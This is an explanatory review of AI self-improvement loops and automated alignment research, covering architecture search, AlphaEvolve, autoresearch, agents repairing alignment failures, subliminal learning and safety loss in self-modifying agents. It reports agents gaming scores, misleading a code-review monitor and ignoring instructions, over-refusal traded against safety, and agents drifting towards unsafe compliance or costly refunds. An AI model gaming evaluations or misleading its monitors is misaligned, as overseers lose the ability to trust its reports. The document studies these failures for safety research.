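The revised paper drops the superintelligence claim and adds two reruns with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each run produced 120 results, and the best raw scores were 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3. The similar scores suggest the search behaves consistently, but they include the judge's marks and come from the smallest models, so they don't confirm the gains at 1.3 billion parameters.

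The same group (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar loop to training data and reinforcement learning algorithms in *ASI-Evolve*. They report an average benchmark gain of 3.96 points from better data selection, and gains over GRPO of up to 12.5 points on a set of competition maths problems.

### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini kernel

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on any program that a computer can score automatically. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop as a form of natural selection, in which a language model alters the code of some of the better programs to produce new candidates.

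According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system then compiles each candidate, runs the evaluator, and returns only high-ranking, correct programs to a database from which it draws future parents. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, the database preserves a variety of ideas. It can hold several separate populations, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

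*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists several uses of AlphaEvolve, including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and kernels for multiplying matrices. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, and training a language model involves a huge number of matrix multiplications. To fit a large multiplication onto the chip, the kernel splits the matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing tile sizes in a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini, the model family that powers AlphaEvolve.

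Google DeepMind's original AlphaEvolve paper, by Novikov and colleagues, reported that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures differ so much because the kernel accounts for only a small part of the training time. If a component takes a fraction p of the total and becomes s times as fast, then

time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

With a saving of 0.01 and s = 1.23, p is about 0.053. In a 100-day training run, the kernel would have taken about 5.3 days before the change and 4.3 after. Even reducing the kernel's time to zero would have saved only about 5.3 days.

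A 1% saving is still worth a lot on a very expensive training run, and the company can get it again on later runs that use the same kernel. But savings this small limit how far this kind of loop can go. Ten separate savings of 1% would cut the total by about 9.6%. Each would require a different improvement, and there is less left to gain from components that are already fast.

A faster kernel makes the next Gemini cheaper to train, but it doesn't make Gemini better at finding faster kernels. It may help indirectly if Google spends the savings on a stronger model. Pepe (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, calls agent-designed architectures "a clear step toward recursive self-improvement". To show the full recursive effect, someone would have to put the improved model back into the loop and find that it discovers improvements faster than its predecessor.

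Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve in other fields. The 2026 encryption paper uses it to speed up calculations on encrypted data on Google's chips, and mathematicians have used it to search for new constructions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that subject experts spent many months on setup, discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The method doesn't seem to depend on Google's models, since *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

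### Autoresearch and the five-minute experiment

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, an improvement loop small enough to run on one GPU. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and the training code, and the agent can rewrite any of it. The third holds the agent's instructions, which a person writes.

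The agent edits the training file, trains a model for exactly five minutes and checks one score. According to *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* (Garry's List), the agent saves each successful edit as a commit, so a person can later inspect or undo it. techntrek (2026) puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

The score is the number of bits per byte on validation text, which the model hasn't trained on:

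bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token) / number of bytes

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. A model that predicts the text better gets a lower score. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps scores comparable if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.

The fixed time limit deals with the problem in ASI-ARCH's comparison. A model with a slower layer trains on less text in five minutes, so it has to learn more from each token to compensate. But the limit also favours whatever learns fastest at the start. Suppose one setting reaches 1.00 bits per byte after five minutes and 0.90 after two hours, while another reaches 1.02 and then 0.85. The loop would keep the first setting, although the second is better for a two-hour run.

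Karpathy tested whether the gains carried over to a larger model. He let the agent tune a 12-layer model from his nanochat project for about two days, and it found around 20 changes that lowered the validation loss. He reported that all of them also helped a 24-layer model. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. Many of the changes adjusted existing settings, and one added a scaling factor missing from the attention layers.

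This result is more useful than a lower score after five minutes because it measures time saved in a complete training run. But it is one person's report on one codebase, and a model with twice as many layers is still far from the scale of a frontier model.

### When a small test predicts a large one

ASI-ARCH's published results include benchmark accuracy at both 20 million and 340 million parameters for about 100 of the 105 successful designs. The correlation between accuracy at the two sizes is close to zero (about −0.06). The most accurate design at 20 million parameters, HyenaMAFR, scored 40.69 at that size and an unremarkable 43.38 at 340 million. The best design at 340 million scored 44.58, but only 37.03 at the smaller size.

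Training loss was a better guide, with a correlation of about 0.5. One likely reason is that the benchmark scores were noisy. The small models answered 500 questions per benchmark, so an average over seven benchmarks has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The designs' scores had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, so much of the difference between them could be chance. Loss averages over predictions for a huge number of tokens, so it is far more precise.

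Despite the low correlation, the small tests in the exploration stage may do a good job of removing bad designs, even if they can't rank the good ones. The correlation was measured only among designs that had already passed the filters, and correlations tend to be weaker in such a group than among all candidates. If the small tests can't rank the good designs, it makes sense to send many of them to the next stage rather than only the top few, and ASI-ARCH did test about 150.

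Loss, however, can miss abilities that matter. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, ran a search with 16 agents, each with a profile from a different scientific field. When the agents optimised only the language-modelling loss, the improvements they found carried over less consistently to other tests. The main search therefore combined loss with measures of common-sense reasoning and the ability to retrieve a fact from a long text. It divided each gain by a scale based on how much that measure had varied in preliminary experiments, so a benchmark couldn't dominate just because its scores were noisy.

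Liu and colleagues also controlled computation more strictly than ASI-ARCH did. They rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as their baseline, GDN2, and trained more compute-intensive designs on less text to keep total computation equal. After 80 rounds at 150 million parameters, they scaled the best design to 1.3 billion, where it beat GDN2 in every category of test. This is better evidence of transfer to larger models than ASI-ARCH's, although it covers only one design and a roughly ninefold increase in size.

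Small test models and real models can differ in how much text they train on relative to their size, as well as in size itself. ASI-ARCH's smallest models trained on 50 tokens per parameter, its middle ones on about 3 and its largest on about 12. The design that learns best from plenty of text may not be the one that learns fastest from little, so a change in ranking between stages could come from the amount of training as well as the size. The ratio stayed much steadier for the models that Liu and colleagues trained, at roughly 100 and 77 tokens per parameter.

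Many recent models mix linear attention with ordinary attention, and *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that the linear attention layer that performs best on its own is often not the best in a mixture. At 340 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet had the highest accuracy alone, but a mixture with another design, HGRN2, beat it by 1.2 points. A feedback agent that optimizes a layer in isolation may therefore choose one that is not the best for a mixed model.

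AlphaEvolve's kernel avoids most of these difficulties. It performs the same multiplication as before, so the model should learn just as well and only the speed needs testing. Google can measure that directly on the same chips, with matrices of the shapes Gemini uses. A new architecture, by contrast, changes what the model learns, and no short test can fully establish how it will behave after months of training.

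### Exact scores and judged ones

An agent can't easily fake a faster kernel if the evaluator checks the kernel's outputs and times it with a clock the agent can't access. Explaining why the code is elegant doesn't change either result. A model acting as judge is easier to fool, because code can look novel or efficient without being so. The judge also has to apply the same standard to thousands of designs, including types it has never seen.

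ASI-ARCH gives some reason to worry about this. After about 900 experiments, the function σ had flattened further gains in loss and accuracy, so the judge's mark had more influence on the ranking. The marks kept rising until the end. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the designs were becoming more refined, but the marks would also have risen if the search had been adapting to the judge's preferences. The paper doesn't compare the marks with human experts' ratings, which could help distinguish these explanations.

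The judge was also supposed to reward efficiency, yet all five finalists trained more slowly than DeltaNet and used more memory. Gated DeltaNet, which set the standard for full marks, scored below DeltaNet in the final test. Neither fact proves that the judge was wrong, since its score combined several qualities, but timing the training runs would have been a better way to score speed.

Exact scores can mislead as well. A language model must predict each token from earlier ones, but a faulty layer may let it use later tokens during training. Its loss is still measured accurately, but falls sharply because the model is copying the answers. ASI-ARCH discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below the baseline, which would miss a leak that lowers the loss by less. At 340 million parameters, it adds a more reliable check that changes the later tokens and confirms that the model's internal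 values for the earlier ones stay the same. Similarly, if an evaluator tests a kernel on only a few matrix shapes, the kernel may score well but be wrong or slow on others.

Autoresearch bars the agent from editing the scoring code. By contrast, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for designing optimisation algorithms that treats the whole project as editable source code, including the evaluation protocol. It reports gains of 4% to 22% over the best existing methods. Each candidate gets a short training run during the search, and the winner gets a longer one at the end, with twice as many test runs. This final test would expose a lucky score, but if it uses an evaluation file that the agents have changed, it would repeat any error the change introduced.

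## Agents that repair alignment failures in other models

Developers can use improvement loops to make a model safer, as well as faster or more accurate. An alignment failure is behaviour developers don't want, such as lying under pressure or helping with a harmful request. Developers usually correct these failures with further training, but progress is slow because someone has to think of a method, run it, and check that the fix works in new situations without damaging other abilities.

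In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned feedback agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to repair alignment failures in other models. The agents reduced all ten failures they worked on, which is the best evidence so far that feedback agents can make other models safer.

The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced an OpenAI programme to build an automated alignment researcher. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. A month later, Anthropic announced agents that study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that those agents outperformed human researchers.

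### Ten failures and how the agents' fixes scored

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that clearly showed it. The table gives the results from the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the tests penalise | Target model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
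| Deception | Stating something the model privately knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
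| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The last column combines three to five benchmarks per failure. On each benchmark,

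gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For example, one hallucination benchmark started at 0.577, so raising it to 0.80 would close 53% of the gap. The loop then takes the geometric mean across benchmarks, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. The score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

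A combined score can still hide a weak repair. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about feedback and 33% on one about personal disputes. Its combined score of 26% implies that it closed only about 8% on the third, which tests whether a user's stated opinion changes the model's answer to a question. This third benchmark is the closest to the researchers' definition of sycophancy.

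### What the agents could see and change

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their briefing defined the failure, named the scored benchmarks and gave the target model's original scores. They could search the web, read a survey of earlier methods written by four other agents, and study one another's code and results on a shared leaderboard. In each round:

1. An agent chooses a training method and writes a short paper about it before any result exists.
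2. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that trains on benchmark data, on answers the agent wrote itself, or on the output of a larger model. A second monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
3. The approved code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate evaluator runs the safety benchmarks and three capability tests, which cover general knowledge, school maths and following precise instructions. It disqualifies a method that causes a clear loss on any of the three.
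5. The result goes on the leaderboard, and the agent starts again.

The agents could change almost anything about the training but never saw the test questions. The researchers also entirely withheld one benchmark per failure and stored its data under a user account whose files the agents couldn't read. This is stronger protection than the instruction that agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine ignored. But many of the scored benchmarks are public and the agents had web access, so enforcing the ban on using their data depended on the monitor.

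The last test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One model invents a scenario and talks to the target, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles. In the ten main runs, the agents never optimised against these audits.

### Repairing deception in Gemma-2-2B

Gemma-2-2B can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia. But if a user offers it a $200 tip for a different answer, or asks it to continue a passage that names Sydney, it may give the false answer. The agent behind the best method concluded that the model had learned the fact but the pressure changed its answer.

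The agent's method tries to teach the model which of the user's additions to a question to ignore and which to follow. A more obvious repair is to train the model to ignore all additions, but this could make it worse at following instructions, such as a request to answer in three bullet points.

The method first collects the model's own answers to 280 neutral questions. It then adds pressure to the questions and trains the model to keep giving the original answers. Next, it builds pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to continue from the true statement and to correct the false one. Other examples contain harmless formatting requests, and the method keeps only the answers that pass a script's format check.

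The final set has roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Training minimises the same kind of log-probability measure that autoresearch uses as its score, but counts only the tokens in the answers, which makes those answers more likely. The method uses LoRA, a low-compute form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them. The additions apply only to the attention layers, because the agent cited research suggesting that factual knowledge is stored elsewhere in the network.

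The retrained model closed 82% of the gap on the three benchmarks and also did better on the hidden one. It improved less in the Petri audits, where its average score over 100 three-turn conversations fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way to a perfect score of 1. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, so searching from there to the top had no detectable benefit in the audits. The prompt injection score improved far more, from 8.7 to 2.1, but methods in the middle of the leaderboard had already achieved most of that gain.

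### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human baseline was 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it, as it did for the 80 identical harnesses.

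On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%. This compares the agents' best work with the humans' average, and Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human idea at 20%. The two leading methods both worked mainly by training the model towards its own honest answers, so the agents probably gained more from repeated testing than from a better initial idea.

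In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups performed about equally well. This suggests that once the benchmarks exist, a researcher's starting idea adds little. It doesn't show that human research is unnecessary, because both groups had access to the same research literature.

The agents also have a cost advantage, although it is smaller than the difference in hourly rates. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. For a similar sum, the agents produce well over a hundred tested methods, compared with one untested idea from the researcher.

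### How well the repairs held

The top method on every leaderboard beat the untrained model on its hidden benchmark. The same methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they improved the audit scores for almost every failure.

The hidden benchmarks were deliberately similar to the visible ones. The test for power seeking, for example, used new games from a collection the agents had already optimised against. A repair for lying under pressure might therefore do nothing to stop a model from lying when instructed to, which Chen and colleagues regard as a different mechanism.

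Using several benchmarks at once was essential. When one team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a related one, and it made the model worse on another (−12%). Three similar experiments with jailbreaks also produced no general improvement.

### The cost to other behaviour

Anthropic's summary says the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The revised paper says "largely preserving", which is more accurate. Scores for following instructions fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. One of those five was the deception repair, despite the formatting examples meant to prevent the drop. Maths scores also fell by 10 points after the reward-hacking repair.

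The repairs probably did weaken instruction-following, since scores fell in all ten cases. If training had no effect, the chance of that would be about 1 in 1,000. The ten repairs involved only five different models, but even if results for the same model always moved together, the chance would be 1 in 32. The evaluator allowed each drop because it was small enough to be noise. At these sample sizes, the evaluator can miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points.

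Refusal can be a more serious side effect, because a model that refuses everything looks very safe on a test of harmful requests. In the experiments with single jailbreak benchmarks, some methods left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests. A check for excessive refusal rejected these methods, although their safety scores were much higher than those of the methods that passed.

The same conflict appeared when 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten safety problems at once in GLM-4-32B, a larger open model. The best accepted version scored 21.6 out of 100. Another version scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had this problem. The agents could improve all ten behaviours together, so the main conflict was between overall safety and willingness to help.

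### Attempts to cheat

After the runs, a monitor examined all 1,601 proposed methods and the agents' written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score; one agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases fell into more than one group.

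Only one of these methods reached the top three on a leaderboard, after a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The true rate may be higher than 2.4% because the monitor may have missed some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, though future models may not.

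### The case for automated repair

The agents are useful partly because each successful run produces a program that someone can apply to another model, along with a readable account of how it works. As more AI systems help to build their successors, safety research could fall behind if every experiment has to wait for a person. Other loops that optimise for performance can also erode safe behaviour, and a repair loop could restore it if someone has a test for what was lost.

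*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing evidence of safety that contains undetected errors. This could happen without sabotage, because much alignment work involves judgments that are hard to check. Chen and colleagues respond by choosing problems where benchmarks can show whether a fix works. This is a sensible start, but it leaves out failures that are new, very rare, or visible only after days of work. The agents have no benchmark score to optimise for those failures, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that safety may improve more slowly than capability as a result.

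A second experiment was closer to how a laboratory might use these agents. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

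Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production training. The figure is based on the number of examples and covers only ten failures, while a released model has to behave well in many other ways. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same type of audit that produced the final score, and no separate hidden test confirmed the result. The experiment is promising, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace production training.

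### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In that experiment Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, so reviewers would naturally check the repair by reading the examples. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed why reading them may not be enough.

Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, they trained a "student" model on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In a more worrying version, the teacher had learned to behave badly, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. Its student still gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions.

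The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one built on Qwen2.5. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change d to its weights. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

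d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, though it may not move closer either. This holds even if the prompts have nothing to do with the trait, but it isn't guaranteed if the student and teacher have different starting weights.

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in Gemma-3-4B, but found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, and notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose the training procedure behind the most reliable demonstrations. If LoRA is the cause, full fine-tuning would be safer, but automated repairs that use LoRA, like the one for deception, would still be at risk.

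The ten main repairs carried little risk of Claude passing on its own traits, because the target models came from other companies and the agents weren't allowed to write the training answers. But 74% of the proposed methods trained a model on its own output, so the teacher and student necessarily shared a base model. The best method for reducing sycophancy adjusted the target's internal activity, then trained the original model to imitate the adjusted version. If the adjustment also made the model more stubborn or less careful, the original could learn those traits too.

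Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 belong to the same family, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether they share a base. Product names don't reliably show which models do. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have different names, but they could pass traits to each other in the original experiments, reportedly because they had the same initial weights. The winning data for Opus 4.8 came from simple templates and public datasets, which leaves less room for Sonnet's own habits than free writing would. There is no evidence that a trait passed between Sonnet and Opus.

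The risk would grow if the repairing agent wrote the answers itself and shared a base model with its target. An unwanted trait could then enter the target through examples that look harmless to human reviewers and the monitor. If each model repaired its successor, the trait could persist for generations. An audit would catch the trait only if it tested for it, and a judge from the same model family might also miss it.

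A laboratory could reduce the risk by having a model with a different base write the answers, though this might mean using a weaker model or a competitor's. It could also test for the effect directly by training two copies of the target on the same prompts, one with answers from the related model and one with those from an unrelated model of similar quality, and comparing a wide range of their behaviour. If a trait appeared only in the first copy, and kept appearing when the laboratory repeated the training, it probably came from the related model's answers.

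## Loss of safe behaviour in agents that modify themselves

Chen and colleagues' repair agents made models safer because their score measured safety. Most improvement loops score only how well the target system does its tasks. If a change makes a coding agent better at fixing bugs but also more willing to write malware, a loop that counts only fixed bugs will keep the change.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether self-improving agents lose safe behaviour in this way. They call this misevolution, meaning harm that arises as a side effect of self-improvement, without an attacker or deliberately harmful training data. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow, which is the sequence of model calls it makes to complete a task. The table gives the main before-and-after results. The malware test, RedCode-Gen, consists of 160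 requests for malicious code such as spyware and ransomware.

| What changed | System and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Malware requests refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Risky computer tasks that ended in an unsafe action | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
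| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

### Why a loop loses what it doesn't measure

An acceptance rule that scores only task success will accept a change that improves task success even if it also makes the agent slightly less safe. In principle, safety could drift upwards just as easily, but if an agent already refuses 99% of harmful requests, its refusal rate can rise by only one percentage point and could fall by as much as 99.

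Small losses of safe behaviour can add up as an agent modifies itself. If each accepted change removes 1% of the remaining refusals, twenty changes leave 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 of them, and a refusal rate that starts at 99% falls to about 81%. On a test of 160 requests, each change would alter only one or two answers, too few to distinguish from chance.

Sometimes the loop selects against safety. When an agent is scored on ordinary programming problems, there is nothing it should refuse, so every refusal is a mistake. A change that makes the agent more willing to attempt any task can only help its score.

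### Self-training and the weights

Absolute-Zero trains a single model that alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. A Python interpreter checks the answers. The model earns rewards for posing problems of useful difficulty and for solving them correctly, and neither reward measures how it responds to harmful requests.

Shao and colleagues compared four published Absolute-Zero models with the models they started from. On SALAD-Bench, a set of about 21,000 harmful prompts, the share of safe answers fell by between 5.7 and 9.4 points. They also ran Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Safety declined gradually. Some of the individual drops on HarmBench could be noise because the set is small, but all four published models got worse on both benchmarks, and SALAD-Bench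 is large enough to rule out noise as the cause of its drops.

It is less clear what these models lost. Absolute-Zero starts from base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the usual safety training. Before self-training, they already gave unsafe answers to 18% to 27% of the SALAD-Bench prompts. Some of their "safe" answers may have been too poor to be harmful, in which case part of the decline in safety reflects a gain in competence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models with thorough safety training. AgentGen is a better test in this respect, because it trains Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a finished chat model, on planning tasks in environments that a language model generated. The model's safety score also fell.

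SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and trains itself on tasks of increasing difficulty that target its recent failures. In one test case, a user asked it to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to startle people on social media. The original agent refused, but the self-trained agent began the edit. Across all test cases, the rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after self-training. It rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on captchas. The overall rise is more reliable than the result for any single category, because the test had only 140 cases spread over ten categories.

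A more capable agent will finish more tasks of every kind, including harmful ones. To allow for this, Shao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the agent attempted the unsafe action, regardless of success. The trained agent was also worse on this measure in most categories.

### Memories of bug fixes and refunds

SE-Agent, an unrelated system despite its name, learns without changing its weights. It distils its past attempts into written strategies and adds them to its prompt for later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and then gave it the malware requests. The agent refused 87 of the 160 requests, down from 159 before it had any stored strategies. Successful attacks rose from one (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%), and on the other 40 requests the agent neither refused nor fully complied.

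This is the most striking result in the study, because the model refused almost every harmful request at first and the memories were about fixing bugs. An important weakness is that the prompt with the memories also told the agent to learn from past successes and use them to complete the current task, and that instruction alone could make a model more compliant. A comparison with equally long but uninformative notes would show how much of the drop in refusals came from the stored experience.

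In another experiment, a customer-service agent learned from its ratings. One model played the customers, another played the agent, and an evaluator scored each reply. The agent's memory recorded its past actions, the customer's rating of each, and how often each type of action had succeeded. Every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues tested the agent on ten fixed queries.

The agent behaved well until about round 60 and then abruptly got worse. The logs recorded that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then associated refunds with high ratings and came to prefer giving refunds whatever the customer had asked for. As with the invented shop's count of complaints, there was no way to tell a good decision from an expensive one by looking at the ratings.

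This simulation is better as an illustration than as a measurement. It used ten test queries, so a single answer changes the rate by ten percentage points. The evaluator's instructions in the appendix also don't match the scenario. They describe a customer who gives high scores only to a sales representative who lies about a drone, so it is hard to know exactly what the simulated customers were rewarding.

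Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a memory of three past successes and three past failures, followed by a new request. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average with these memories, and in none without them. In one case, a medical agent whose records favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Because people wrote the memories, the experiment shows how models respond to misleading experience, but not how often an agent would accumulate it on its own.

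### AFlow and the best of three answers

AFlow searches for a better workflow without changing the model. It represents each workflow as code that specifies which model calls to make and how to combine the results. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of workflow variants, runs them on test tasks, and mostly extends the branches that have scored well while still trying others.

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the search began with a workflow that asked the model once and returned the answer. After 20 rounds on problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python exercises, the winning workflow asked for three separate solutions and had the model select from them. Refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although nothing about this workflow looks dangerous.

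A simple calculation suggests why. If the selection step prefers any full answer to a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three drafts do. With independent drafts, the chance of that is

0.363³ ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. Real drafts of the same request tend to agree with each other, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows how a workflow can lose most of its refusals while the model inside it stays exactly as it was. Shao and colleagues also found that the selection step favoured detail. In one case it passed over a draft that only printed messages and chose one that really contacted an attacker's server.

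The opposite rule is to refuse if any of the three drafts is a refusal. Under the same assumption, an agent using it would refuse 1 − 0.637³ ≈ 74% of malware requests, but it would also refuse a larger share of legitimate requests. AFlow's search would not favour this rule, because HumanEval rewards only working code.

### Tools that agents write or borrow

The evidence on tools is weaker. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of related tasks. In one pair, the agent might write a function that unpacks an archive file in the first task, and could reuse it in the second on an archive containing a file path designed to reach outside the destination folder. A judge found security flaws in 65.5% of the second tasks, averaged over eight models.

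The test did not compare these agents with ones that wrote fresh code each time. The result shows that the models often wrote or used code insecurely, but this may have nothing to do with keeping tools for later. A separate example better illustrates the risk of reuse. An agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

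Agents also seldom noticed malicious code that the researchers had hidden in popular GitHub projects. The best of six models rejected only 7.3% of the 371 altered projects. The instructions told the models to rely mainly on each project's readme file and to treat the code as a reference, which did little to encourage careful inspection.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so its exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. A newer model may refuse harmful requests more reliably before it starts modifying itself. It would then lose safe behaviour more slowly, but an acceptance rule that ignores safety would still keep modifications that cause such losses.

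### When the agent judges its own changes

An agent with good values might notice that a change was making it worse and reject it. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions they read before every conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, try it in test conversations, and then adopt it, discard it or declare that it had finished. Each model had three runs with no assigned goal, three in which it was asked to make itself happier, and three in which it was asked to make itself better, for a total of 54 runs.

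The models differed greatly in whether they ever stopped. To see whether the changes in the "better" runs had helped, Stroganov regenerated answers to the models' own test questions under the old and new prompts. The same model then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each answer, and Stroganov counted its choice only if it stayed the same when their order was reversed.

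| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o went through 101 versions in one run and was still making changes when the experiment ended. It described its edits as significant improvements, but many only swapped one adjective for another. GPT-5.1 made its answers worse more often than better and didn't detect this. Across 631 notes and explanations, no model mentioned the possibility that a difference between two versions was due to chance.

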